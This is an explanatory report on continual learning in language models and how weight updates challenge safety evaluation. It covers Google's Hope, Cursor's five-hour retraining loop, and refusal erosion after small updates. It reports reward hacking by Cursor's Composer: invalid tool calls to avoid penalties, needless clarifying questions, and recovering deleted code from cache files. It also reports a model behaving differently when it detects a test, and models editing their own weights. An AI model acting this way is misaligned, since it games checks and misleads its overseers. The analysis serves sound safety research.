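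In November, Behrouz and Mirrokni presented Nested Learning as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The more cautious December paper reports less forgetting in the tasks studied but states that the problem is not solved in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some old information to store new information.

Outside attempts to reproduce Hope are much smaller. *HOPE*, by smallhours19, is an unofficial version with 30.6 million parameters, about a fortieth of Google's larger model. It trained for about seven hours on one graphics processor, on texts of 2K bytes, and still worked on texts of 8K. The developer notes that Google has released no official code or weights, and had to add stabilising measures that Google's paper does not mention. *Nested Learning Reproduction* implements the update rules and checks them with automated tests.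 These projects show that others can build the mechanism, but they can't confirm the results at 1.3 billion parameters.

### Why a learned update rule is harder to predict

With a fixed update rule such as TTT-E2E's, a tester knows which loss each step is meant to reduce and how large the learning rate is. Titans is less predictable because its learning rate, momentum and forgetting vary from token to token, but the functions that set them are fixed, so a tester can study those functions before release. In Hope, the functions themselves change with the text the model has processed, so the same sentence may change the weights much more in one conversation than in another.

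A one-number version shows how this happens. Hope's rule first weakens whatever the memory holds under the current key, then moves the memory towards its self-made target. If the key is always 1, each memory M changes to

M × [(1 − α) − η(2 − v)]

where v is the value that the value memory produces for the token. Keep α at 0.1 and η at 0.5, and suppose the value memory starts at 1 and the token is also 1, so that v = 1. The factor in brackets is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and every memory shrinks to 40% of its size. This includes the value memory, so when the same token comes again, v is only 0.4. The factor is now 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and the memories shrink to a tenth.

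The second reading erased a much larger share of the memory than the first, even though the token and the formula were the same. In Hope, α and η would have changed as well. Hope's memories are also small networks with many weights, so working out the effect of a passage by hand isn't feasible.

The loop can also make the memory grow. With η = 1 and v = −1, the factor is 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, so the memory more than doubles in size and changes sign. The enlarged memories then help determine the next update. In *VisionHOPE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they used a linear form of Hope's rule in image models with up to 91 million parameters. Without a limit on the self-generated part of the update, the calculation broke down early in training.

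They solved it by limiting the step size at each token, and proved that with these limits the memory's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) never increases. The largest model still classified 85.6% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, compared with 85.5% for the best alternative they tested at that scale. In a smaller model, self-modification itself raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, from 81.7% to 82.3%.

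This proof makes a learned rule easier to trust in one respect, because a memory that never grows can never move further from its starting weights than twice their original size. Behaviour can still change a lot within that limit, since a memory can lose everything it held at the start without growing. The bound would help a tester rule out runaway updates, but not a gradual loss of refusals.

A model with a learned update rule can still be tested. If the developer resets every part of Hope after each text, Hope is a fixed function of that text, just as TTT-E2E is. But the tester can no longer reliably predict the next update from earlier ones, so results from one reading history are weaker evidence about how the model will behave after another.

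### What a tester would have to fix or vary

A test result for Hope describes the model in a particular state, which includes the current weights, the momentum, the gradients that slow MLPs have collected but not yet applied, and the number of tokens left before each of these MLPs changes. Two copies with identical weights can therefore respond differently to the next passage. In the earlier one-number example with momentum, the memory was at 0.95 and about to move to 1.13. If the momentum had been zero at that point, the memory would have moved to 0.88 instead.

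The simplest test starts from the released state, with every memory at its learned starting weights. A fuller test would first have the model read different kinds of text, which might include ordinary conversation, technical discussions of software vulnerabilities, and long exchanges in which users argue with the model's refusals. Testers would ask the same dangerous questions after each kind. All the memories learn from the same stream, so testers would not have to try every combination of fast and slow contents. But a stream long enough to change the slowest memory will also have changed the fastest one many times.

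Testers with access to the weights could separate the two effects. If the model has stopped refusing a request, they could clear the fast memory, leave the slow MLPs unchanged, and repeat the request. If the refusal returns, the fast memory was at least part of the cause. If it does not, the change is probably in a slower part, where it is likely to last longer.

A slow MLP with a chunk length of 2,048 stays the same for 2,047 tokens and then takes in the whole chunk in one update, so the timing of a test matters. As with TTT-E2E, testing in short conversations with a reset after each would never trigger an update. Testers should therefore ask the same question shortly before and after each chunk boundary, including those of the slowest MLP. If that MLP updated only once every million tokens, a long series of tests could pass without revealing a safety problem.

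The developer also has to decide what the model keeps between users. Hope's memories have learned starting weights, and a developer could reset the memories to those weights for each new conversation. But Nested Learning is meant to let knowledge outlast its context. A product could clear only the fast memory after each conversation and let the slow MLPs keep learning from everyone. Each user would then seem to get a fresh start, while the slow MLPs carried over the effects of other people's conversations. To check for this, testers would need to simulate a series of users as well as long conversations with a single user.

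The research so far contains no such tests. *Titans* reports experiments on language, common sense, recall, DNA sequences and forecasting, and *Nested Learning* reports experiments on language, recall, continual learning, simple formal languages and training methods. Neither paper measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, or whether text it reads can stop it from refusing them. Peng and colleagues tested only image recognition. The models that Google trained from scratch, like those in the TTT-E2E experiments, were base models that had not been trained to refuse requests.

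The security study *Prompt Injection Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) uses Hope's name and reports a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The system gave secure responses in 84.4% of cases and had no high-risk breaches. However, its fast, medium and long-term memories are a context window and stores of text around language models whose weights never changed. The results are therefore evidence about text memory, not about how Hope learns.

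## The companies' move toward continual learning since 2025

Google's researchers designed Hope so that a model could go on learning after its release. Other AI companies want the same thing, but most of what they have shipped is simpler. In the industry, "continual learning" can mean a product that saves notes as text, a model that its developer often retrains on data from its use, or a model whose weights change for a particular user or conversation. Many products now save notes, and Cursor already retrains often. Changing weights for each user or conversation is still a research subject.

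### Learning on the job

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave 2032 as his median date for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person, for any white-collar work. For example, an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AI to speed up AI research first, put even odds on this happening by the end of 2028. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a later part of the essay series on LLM agents, collects these forecasts and others. It also quotes the essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (October 2025), which called long-term memory storage the most uncertain gap between current models and artificial general intelligence (AGI). GPT-4 and GPT-5 had both scored zero on that kind of storage.

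*Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains the gap by comparing language models with the brain. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus, which helps explain catastrophic forgetting.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), wants its product to keep learning after release. In November 2025 he told Patel that even a human is not an AGI, because people start with limited knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagined releasing a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little, is eager to learn, and goes on to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that copies of the model could learn different jobs at the same time and then merge what they had learned. Sutskever thought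 such a learner was 5 to 20 years away, and said that any plan would include releasing it gradually.

Under this plan, an evaluation before release would test the model before it had learned a job, but the public would mostly use versions that had since learned to work as programmers or doctors. The model might learn the dangerous abilities that evaluators look for, such as skill in breaking into computers, while doing that work.

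People at Anthropic sounded more confident about the timing. *Perspectives on continual learning* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in July 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was easier than it seemed. In December 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, expected a satisfying solution in 2026. In October 2025, however, Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, had listed continual learning among problems that would take about a decade to solve.

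### What users have today

Text memory is the common form of continual learning. ChatGPT and Claude save short notes about a user and read them in later conversations. Coding agents also read instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, and "skill" files that explain how to do a recurring task. Early versions often saved irrelevant notes or brought notes up at the wrong moment, but later versions have improved. In February 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball described how Claude Opus 4.6 searched his old projects before starting a new one. For example, it would find that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months before, and plan for it. Ball saw this as a kind of on-the-job learning that required no new breakthrough.

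In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, the blogger nathom imagines that Anthropic trains a new model every month on successful sessions from its coding agent. Each new model would be better at programming in general, but it still wouldn't know what happened on a customer's project the day before. A company that retrains often therefore still needs text memory, and evaluators have to consider both the retraining and the memory.

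Models that change their weights for each user have not become ordinary products. Neither Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* nor Wilf-Townsend, writing in December 2025, found this ability in any frontier model. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) still described language models as normally trained once, frozen and deployed. One safety researcher surveyed in *Perspectives on continual learning* thought the labs had held back because they can't know what users will write, and so can't control what the model would become.

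### Prototypes that change the weights for good

Researchers have meanwhile built language models that keep what they learn in their weights. SEAL, published by a group at MIT in June 2025, has a model write its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes notes that restate it and draw out its implications, and trains on those notes through an adapter. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for notes that lead to better answers after the update. After this training, the model answered 47.0% of questions about passages it could no longer see, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Training on notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%. But as SEAL took in one passage after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

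Two other methods try to reduce this forgetting. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), gave a model a large table of memory entries and updated only those it used unusually heavily when processing the new facts. Its score on general knowledge questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 71% when the model learned the same facts through an adapter, with its main weights frozen, and by 89% when all its weights could change.

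A model usually does a task better with a worked example in its prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used a model with the example to teach the same model without it. The model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

Fan and colleagues did without gradient steps altogether. They gave Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, its own graded answers to practice maths problems and a programming session in which it could read and change its own weights. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, while the software blocked any form of training. One of the tools they supplied changes a weight matrix W to

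W′ = W − αuuᵀW

Here u is a direction in the model's internal activity, written as a vector of length one, and α is the fraction of the output along u to remove. If W would produce the output (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then α = 0.5 halves the part along u and leaves the rest unchanged, giving (1.5, 4).

In eight sessions the model withdrew its edit five times. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Part of the gain came from finishing more answers. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated one sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. Smaller models did badly at editing themselves. The version with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

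Each session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another. The researchers' software tested each edit on reserved maths problems before the model submitted it. This test is a small release gate, but it measures only accuracy, so an edit that also weakened the model's refusals could pass. The method also shows that weights can change without a training run. To change its own weights, a model needs permission to write to them and little more than the ability to run itself.

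### How much agents learn from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AI agents improve as they work through a series of related tasks. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure names and inconsistent formats. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for other products. An agent that learns such quirks needs fewer queries to answer later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other series include forecasting disease outbreaks, playing poker and working in an unfamiliar codebase.

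A strong model might do well on all of these without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every task, and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.4 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.6, a gain of 25%. The best system's gain was roughly that size.

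| How the agent keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, which shortens long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Mem0, which retrieves saved memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Notes that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
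| ACE, which maintains a "playbook" | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notes that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their evidence is much stronger for ACE than for Mem0. Mem0 matched the plain history with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error for those two systems are 6 and 9 percentage points. ACE cost over three times as much as the plain history and gained less than half as much.

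Agents held on to wrong early beliefs despite feedback, and saved memories often led them to apply outdated or false generalisations. The researchers also measured performance on the first task after conditions changed, before the systems had any new feedback. ACE and the plain history with GPT-5.4 carried over almost nothing useful to that task. Most of their gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions.

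The benchmark tested models from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Because it tested only systems that store their experience as text, it does not show whether weight updates would close any of the remaining gap.

### Is text enough?

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, by the blogger HunterJay, makes the fullest case for storing what a model learns as text. After each task, the model would write short memories that always stay in its context, and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose it can read 1 million tokens at once and reserves half of them for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can compress the old memories and keep adding to them. Developers could train models to write useful notes by scoring how well a fresh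 copy performs with them.

When a new model comes out, a customer can also give it the old model's text notes, but weight changes made for the old model would have to be learned again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in February 2026, when he predicted that skills and context would be good enough for most purposes within the year. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* is more cautious, because a model can become incoherent long before its context is full, and much of what an employee knows has never been written down.

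The TTT-E2E researchers prefer weight updates. In a comparison that NVIDIA published, they liken training on new text to updating the brain, and looking things up to consulting a notepad. They think the brain matters more for productivity, though a notepad helps with details. *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention* (McDermott, 2026) argues that lifelong learning needs fast weights in place of attention's growing store of keys and values, but acknowledges that current versions either hold too little or take too much computation to update.

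Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes a stronger claim in the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He predicts that a language model trained on data containing no linear algebra would fail to extend the subject if given several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Each concept depends on others (eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication), and the model has only a fixed number of layers to work through them before it produces the next token. It can write notes, but it has to read them with the same unchanged weights, so it would not understand the notes any better than the textbooks. A human student can eventually follow the textbooks because her brain changes over weeks of study.

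A commenter replied that the notes could do more than Byrnes thinks. A model could learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and the stored keys and values for those explanations would work much like updated weights. The equivalence between attention and a gradient step partly supports this reply. But it covers only one step, and another commenter pointed out that a model with D layers can imitate only about D successive gradient steps in one pass, however long its context is. The model can continue past that limit by writing its thoughts down, but it must then pass along everything it has worked out one token at a time.

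Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it, so this part of the dispute rests mostly on intuition about how much a model can work out in one pass. Byrnes doubts that language models can invent one new field after another by any method, but he thinks that if they can, they will need weight updates to do it. When another commenter raised Doc-to-LoRA, a method from the company Sakana AI that turns a document into an adapter almost instantly, Byrnes replied that it was not the kind of learning he meant.

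His argument and HunterJay's are largely compatible. An assistant that answers a company's phones has to remember many facts, but it seldom has to invent a branch of mathematics. Byrnes's critic similarly argued that much AI research may need few new concepts, because the model already knows the existing fields from training. Text could therefore be enough for most jobs even if Byrnes is right about the hardest research.

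### Inside the company first

According to the essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, companies are somewhat unlikely to give the public agents whose weights can change without limit in ways nobody can read, especially if text-based agents can do most office jobs. Companies might keep such agents for their own staff and a few trusted partners who work on problems like cancer research. They would release snapshots to everyone else as often as they could test them.

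In that case the frozen-model premise would still hold for the public but not inside the company, where staff would work with a model that had gone on learning since its last full evaluation. The essay describes the likelihood of this arrangement as uncertain, and competition could disrupt it. The essay predicts that open-source developers will release agents with unlimited weight updates once the technique is widespread. If those agents were much more capable, the large companies would have a reason to follow.

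The survey of safety researchers shows little agreement about the timing. Five of the seven who answered thought continual-learning agents would probably not be widespread within three years, but four of six thought the first AI able to do most of the world's paid work would probably be a continual-learning agent. The sample is tiny, and some respondents thought the question was only about weight updates. Everyone who answered expected continual learning to give attackers more ways to train away a model's safeguards.

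Text-based agents would be easier to inspect, but the essay describes problems with them too. An agent whose experience is stored entirely in files could copy them to start new agents with the same habits, without stealing any weights. Before release, evaluators could write a memory file of the right length, but they would struggle to imitate months of real memories, because later entries depend on what the agent did and learned earlier.

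## A product retrained every few hours: Cursor's Composer

Most companies store what their products learn as text, but Cursor has also retrained Composer, the model in its coding tool, on users' reactions. In March 2026 it was releasing new weights as often as every five hours. Each snapshot had to pass automated tests before release, but Cursor had only hours for each round of testing. The tool became Grok Build at the end of November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

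### Cursor Tab, the forerunner

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever the user types or moves the cursor, but shows a suggestion only if it is confident enough. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor trained Tab on the suggestions that users accepted or rejected. Tab was then handling more than 400 million requests a day.

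The method is reinforcement learning (RL), which gives each of a model's actions a number, the reward, and changes the weights to raise the average reward. In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

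This is positive only when p is above 25%. A model trained on this reward therefore learns to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%, although nobody programs that rule.

The update follows the gradient of the average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[R ∇log π(a | s; θ)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π is the probability the model gave that action, R is the reward, and E is the average over the model's actions. A step along this gradient makes well-rewarded actions more likely and actions with a negative reward less likely.

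The formula holds only if the actions came from the current weights. The training method therefore required Cursor to release each new snapshot to users and collect new data before updating the weights again. For Tab, the release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of use, people accepted about as many suggestions as before. The acceptance rate rose because the model left out suggestions that people would have rejected.

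### The five-hour loop

Composer is a much larger model than Tab and works as an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands. Cursor first trains it in simulated coding environments, which imitate a programmer's computer well but the programmer much less well. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how they used real sessions to fill this gap.

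At the start of each cycle, software in the editor recorded how people responded to the current snapshot. Cursor collected billions of tokens from these sessions and turned the responses into rewards. The post does not list the signals, but Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two that Cursor uses to judge its agents. One is the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's project after a fixed time. For the other, a language model checks the user's reply for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report.

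The training system then calculated a change to all of Composer's weights, using a very large batch of sessions because each one provides little information. In a simulation, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and the system can compare the attempts. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt, as Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, pointed out in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He added that a bad attempt in the product spoils the user's work, whereas in a simulation it wastes some computing time.

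Cursor then ran its test suites on the updated snapshot and released it if they showed no significant regressions. The next cycle began with users' reactions to that release. The main suite, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task description is only 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code.

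Cursor compared the retrained Composer 1.5 with the earlier version in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. The retrained version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor's post gives no baselines or margins of error. All three figures measure usefulness or speed, so a model could improve on all of them while becoming more willing to write malware.

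### Two cases of reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when training teaches a model to earn more reward without doing the intended job better. Jackson and colleagues reported two cases from live training.

The first involved tool calls, which Composer uses to read files or run commands. Cursor's system originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it received no negative reward for discarded examples.

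This can happen even though no update rewards a broken call. Suppose a model attempting a hard task makes a valid attempt 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time, and most valid attempts fail. Each failure makes valid attempts less likely. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so broken calls become more likely, and no update makes them less likely because the system throws the broken calls away. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. The post does not say how anyone noticed the problem.

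In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the share.

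Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide. In a simulation, a hack only raises the score, but in the product it annoys people who are trying to get something done, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This is a good argument for failures that users dislike, such as needless questions. It does not work when the model stops refusing harmful requests, because someone who asked for malware and got it has no reason to complain.

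Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, shows that these problems can become harder to find as models improve. Some of its simulated tasks required the model to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a working program. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format, and used it to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring tools that use AI agents, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. A gate that checked only whether the finished code passed its tests would have counted both as successes.

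### Would the gate have caught them?

Both habits grew through training on the behaviour of released snapshots, so the gate almost certainly let through some snapshots that already had them in a mild form.

CursorBench would probably have missed the broken tool calls, because Composer made them mainly on tasks it was going to fail, and a failed task scores the same whatever the reason. Counting invalid calls would be a better test. Heule and Katz describe alerts in the live product that go off when a tool's error rate rises well above normal for that model. Such an alert could have revealed the problem after release.

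CursorBench was more likely to detect the problem with clarifying questions, since an agent that asks a question and changes no code will fail most editing tasks. A steep fall in editing should have lowered the score, but a small increase in questions after one update might not have. Cursor also has smaller test suites for particular behaviours, though the post doesn't make clear which were part of the gate. One tests how the model handles ambiguous requests and might have shown the problem. Another checks that the model doesn't edit code when the user has only asked a question, and a model that avoids editing could score higher on it.

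A more basic difficulty is that a model may behave differently under test. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes running evaluations on a copy of the production software, so that behaviour in tests exactly matches what users see. But Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in the Sequoia interview that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then behaves differently. Test results from a simulated environment may therefore not hold for the product, however closely the software matches.

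Testing on real users avoids this problem but can miss reward hacking. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system modelled on Tab's training. The system releases a new model if users accept more of its suggestions than before. Training also rewards acceptance, so a model that has found a way to inflate it will pass. To catch this, the release test would have to measure something other than what training rewards.

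### The arithmetic of repeated gates

Five-hour cycles make 4.8 updates a day, or about 1,750 a year. Suppose a developer gives each snapshot 1,000 requests for malware and releases it only if it refuses every one. If the snapshot's true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance that it passes is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. A perfect result therefore rules out failure rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence. A rate just below that remains possible and would produce nearly 3,000 failures per million similar requests. Lowering the limit to 0.03% takes 10,000 requests per snapshot.

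Frequent updates also give bad snapshots more chances to pass. A snapshot with a 0.3% failure rate has a one in 20 chance of passing this gate. If the training loop kept producing snapshots that bad, and the developer tested each on fresh requests, one would pass after 20 attempts on average, or about four days.

Small losses are even harder to detect. Suppose two snapshots both refuse 99% of malware requests, and the developer tests each on a separate random set of 1,000. Chance alone will typically make their scores differ by about 0.4 percentage points, so the developer couldn't tell a real loss of 0.1 points from chance. Detecting it reliably would take more than 100,000 requests per snapshot. Giving both snapshots the same requests reduces that number, because they will respond to most of them the same way.

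If the gate compares each snapshot only with its predecessor, it can miss a 0.1-point drop in the refusal rate at every update. Over the 144 updates in a 30-day month, those drops would add up to 14.4 points and lower the refusal rate from 99% to 84.6%.

That is the worst case, in which every update pushes in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by 0.1 points, the typical total change after 144 updates would be 0.1 × √144, or 1.2 points, because the changes would mostly cancel out. The reward determines which case is closer to reality. Random noise tends to cancel out, but the flaw that favoured clarifying questions pushed Composer the same way in every cycle. A reward that slightly favours compliance over refusal, as in Barez's CodeBot example, could also push the model the same way each time.

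Comparing every snapshot with one fixed reference removes this accumulation. If the gate can reliably detect a drop of one point, it will catch a steady loss of 0.1 points per update after about ten updates, or roughly two days. But a developer who replaces the reference every month, because the product has improved in other ways, allows almost another point of loss each time, or up to 12 points in a year.

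Jackson and colleagues say their gate checks whether an update is worse than the previous version. They don't give a threshold for a significant regression or mention a fixed reference, though Cursor could easily compare a new CursorBench score with older ones.

### Using the same test again

The 0.3% limit also assumes that the test requests did not influence which snapshot the developer ended up with. This is no longer true once the gate has rejected an update. Suppose one update weakens refusals for a type of request that the test set includes, and another weakens them for a type that it leaves out. The gate blocks the first update and releases the second. After many rounds, the model may still refuse all 1,000 test requests but be less safe on others, even if nobody trained it on the test set.

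A short calculation gives the size of the effect in the worst case. Let K be the number of different snapshots that the gate's earlier decisions could have led to. The chance that at least one of them has a failure rate above p and still refuses all 1,000 requests is at most K(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Keeping this chance to 5% gives a limit of about

p = ln(20K) / 1000

With K = 1, the limit is the original 0.3%. If the developer has already used the same requests for 144 earlier gates, under a rule that requires a new test set after one rejection, that rejection could have come at any of the 144 gates or not at all. K is then 145, and the limit rises to 0.8%. With no cap on rejections, K is 2¹⁴⁴ and the limit is 10.3%. The true failure rate may be far lower than these limits, but the test can no longer rule out a rate above 0.3%.

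The calculation covers only pass-or-fail results. If engineers read the failed requests and adjust the training to fix the failures, much more information about the test gets into the model. That may be right for the product, but the model's results on those requests then become poor evidence of how it will handle requests the engineers have not seen.

Fresh tests avoid the problem, but 1,000 new requests for every gate would add up to about 1.75 million a year. A developer could write fewer and keep some in reserve for occasional checks. Cursor regularly builds new versions of CursorBench, mainly to keep up with the harder work that people give to agents. Tasks in the third version involve changes to more than twice as many files and lines as those in the first. Scores on new tests can't be compared directly with old scores, but a developer who has kept the reference snapshot can run it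 on the new tests too.

Chan and Barez's worry that a model will learn from its own tests applies here too. CursorBench takes its tasks from engineers' sessions, and real-time RL also uses sessions as training data, so Cursor would have to exclude those engineers' sessions from training.

### What fits into five hours

The five hours have to cover data collection and training as well as testing. Automated tests still fit because a developer can run them in parallel. Each of Cursor's computing clusters can manage hundreds of thousands of coding environments, so 1,000 short test sessions don't have to take much longer than one. Besides coding tasks, a gate could include refusal tests and check how many tool calls are invalid and what share of responses contain an edit.

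Cost is a more serious limit than time for these tests. Cursor reports an average cost of $0.55 per task for Composer 2.5 on CursorBench 3.1. At that price, a suite of 500 tasks would cost $275 per run and about $480,000 a year if every snapshot had to pass it, which a large company can afford. The most expensive setting on the same leaderboard, for Anthropic's Fable 5, costs $18.02 per task, and at that price the same testing would cost nearly $16 million a year.

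Parallel computing doesn't help when a single test takes too long. An agent can't finish an eight-hour task within the cycle. A five-hour gate also can't measure whether code is still in use a week later, or whether someone finds a security flaw in it after a month. Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen its cycle as Composer takes on longer tasks, since users will then take longer to respond. That would also leave more time for testing.

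Expert red-teaming, in which specialists search for ways to make a model misbehave, usually takes days or weeks. Adding computers doesn't shorten it much, because the specialists study the model's answer to each attack before building the next one. If they spend a week on one snapshot of a model that changes every five hours, the product will be about 34 updates further on when they finish. Their findings can still be useful if the developer turns each successful attack into an automated test for later gates, though these tests won't protect against new weaknesses that later updates introduce.

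A developer could repeat the red-teaming every month or so, but some failures may come and go between rounds. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) found that networks trained with common continual-learning methods forgot a lot when they started on a new task, then largely recovered. Researchers had probably missed this because they normally tested a network only after it had finished each task.

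## Experiments on whether safety training survives small updates

Cursor's published figures for its updates measure usefulness and speed. Other researchers have measured refusals before and after small weight updates, mostly in open-weight models that are smaller and older than the models in today's leading products. They found that the effect on safety training depends heavily on the training data, and that some harmless data does more damage than other harmless data. Their results don't support a rule that every update weakens safety training.

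The concern began with ordinary fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that training on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's refusals, though less than harmful data did. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The same year, Xie, Song and Luo reported that ten harmless examples could undo a model's safety training. In all these studies, somebody chose the data and started the training, whereas a model that updates itself in use learns from whatever users send, sometimes in far smaller amounts.

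### Training on a single request

The smallest updates in these experiments come from a single request. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) had a model take a few gradient steps on a user's request, answer it with the changed weights, and then return to the original weights. The loss was next-token prediction, as in TTT-E2E, and it does not reward refusals. Ouyang, Cai and Hu's adapted Llama-3.1-8B works in much the same way, but on long prompts.

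The researchers used seven open-weight models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They gave each model 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and sampled ten answers to each. Another language model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether each answer was harmful.

Their main measure is ASR@10 (attack success rate over ten tries), the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully at least once in ten attempts. The term is used even when nobody is attacking the model. The measure is demanding because a persistent user can ask again. If each try had an independent 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, ASR@10 would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

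With no attacker, the model trained only on the plain request. Average ASR@10 rose from 4% to 17% when the updates went into an adapter, and the share of individual answers that were harmful rose from 1.2% to 8%. The researchers also had enough compute to update all the weights of the five smaller models, whose average ASR@10 rose from 4.4% to 20.4%. The table gives ASR@10 for the adapter version, where each request counts for two percentage points.

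| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Average | 4.0% | 12.9% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 5.7% |

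The 17% average takes each model at its worst number of steps, so no column averages 17%. Picking the worst of four noisy results would, by chance alone, raise the average from 4% to only about 7%. So most of the rise is real, and nearly all of it comes from four small models. The two large models barely changed. Llama 3 70B went from answering two harmful requests to answering at most four, and Qwen3 32B never answered more than one.

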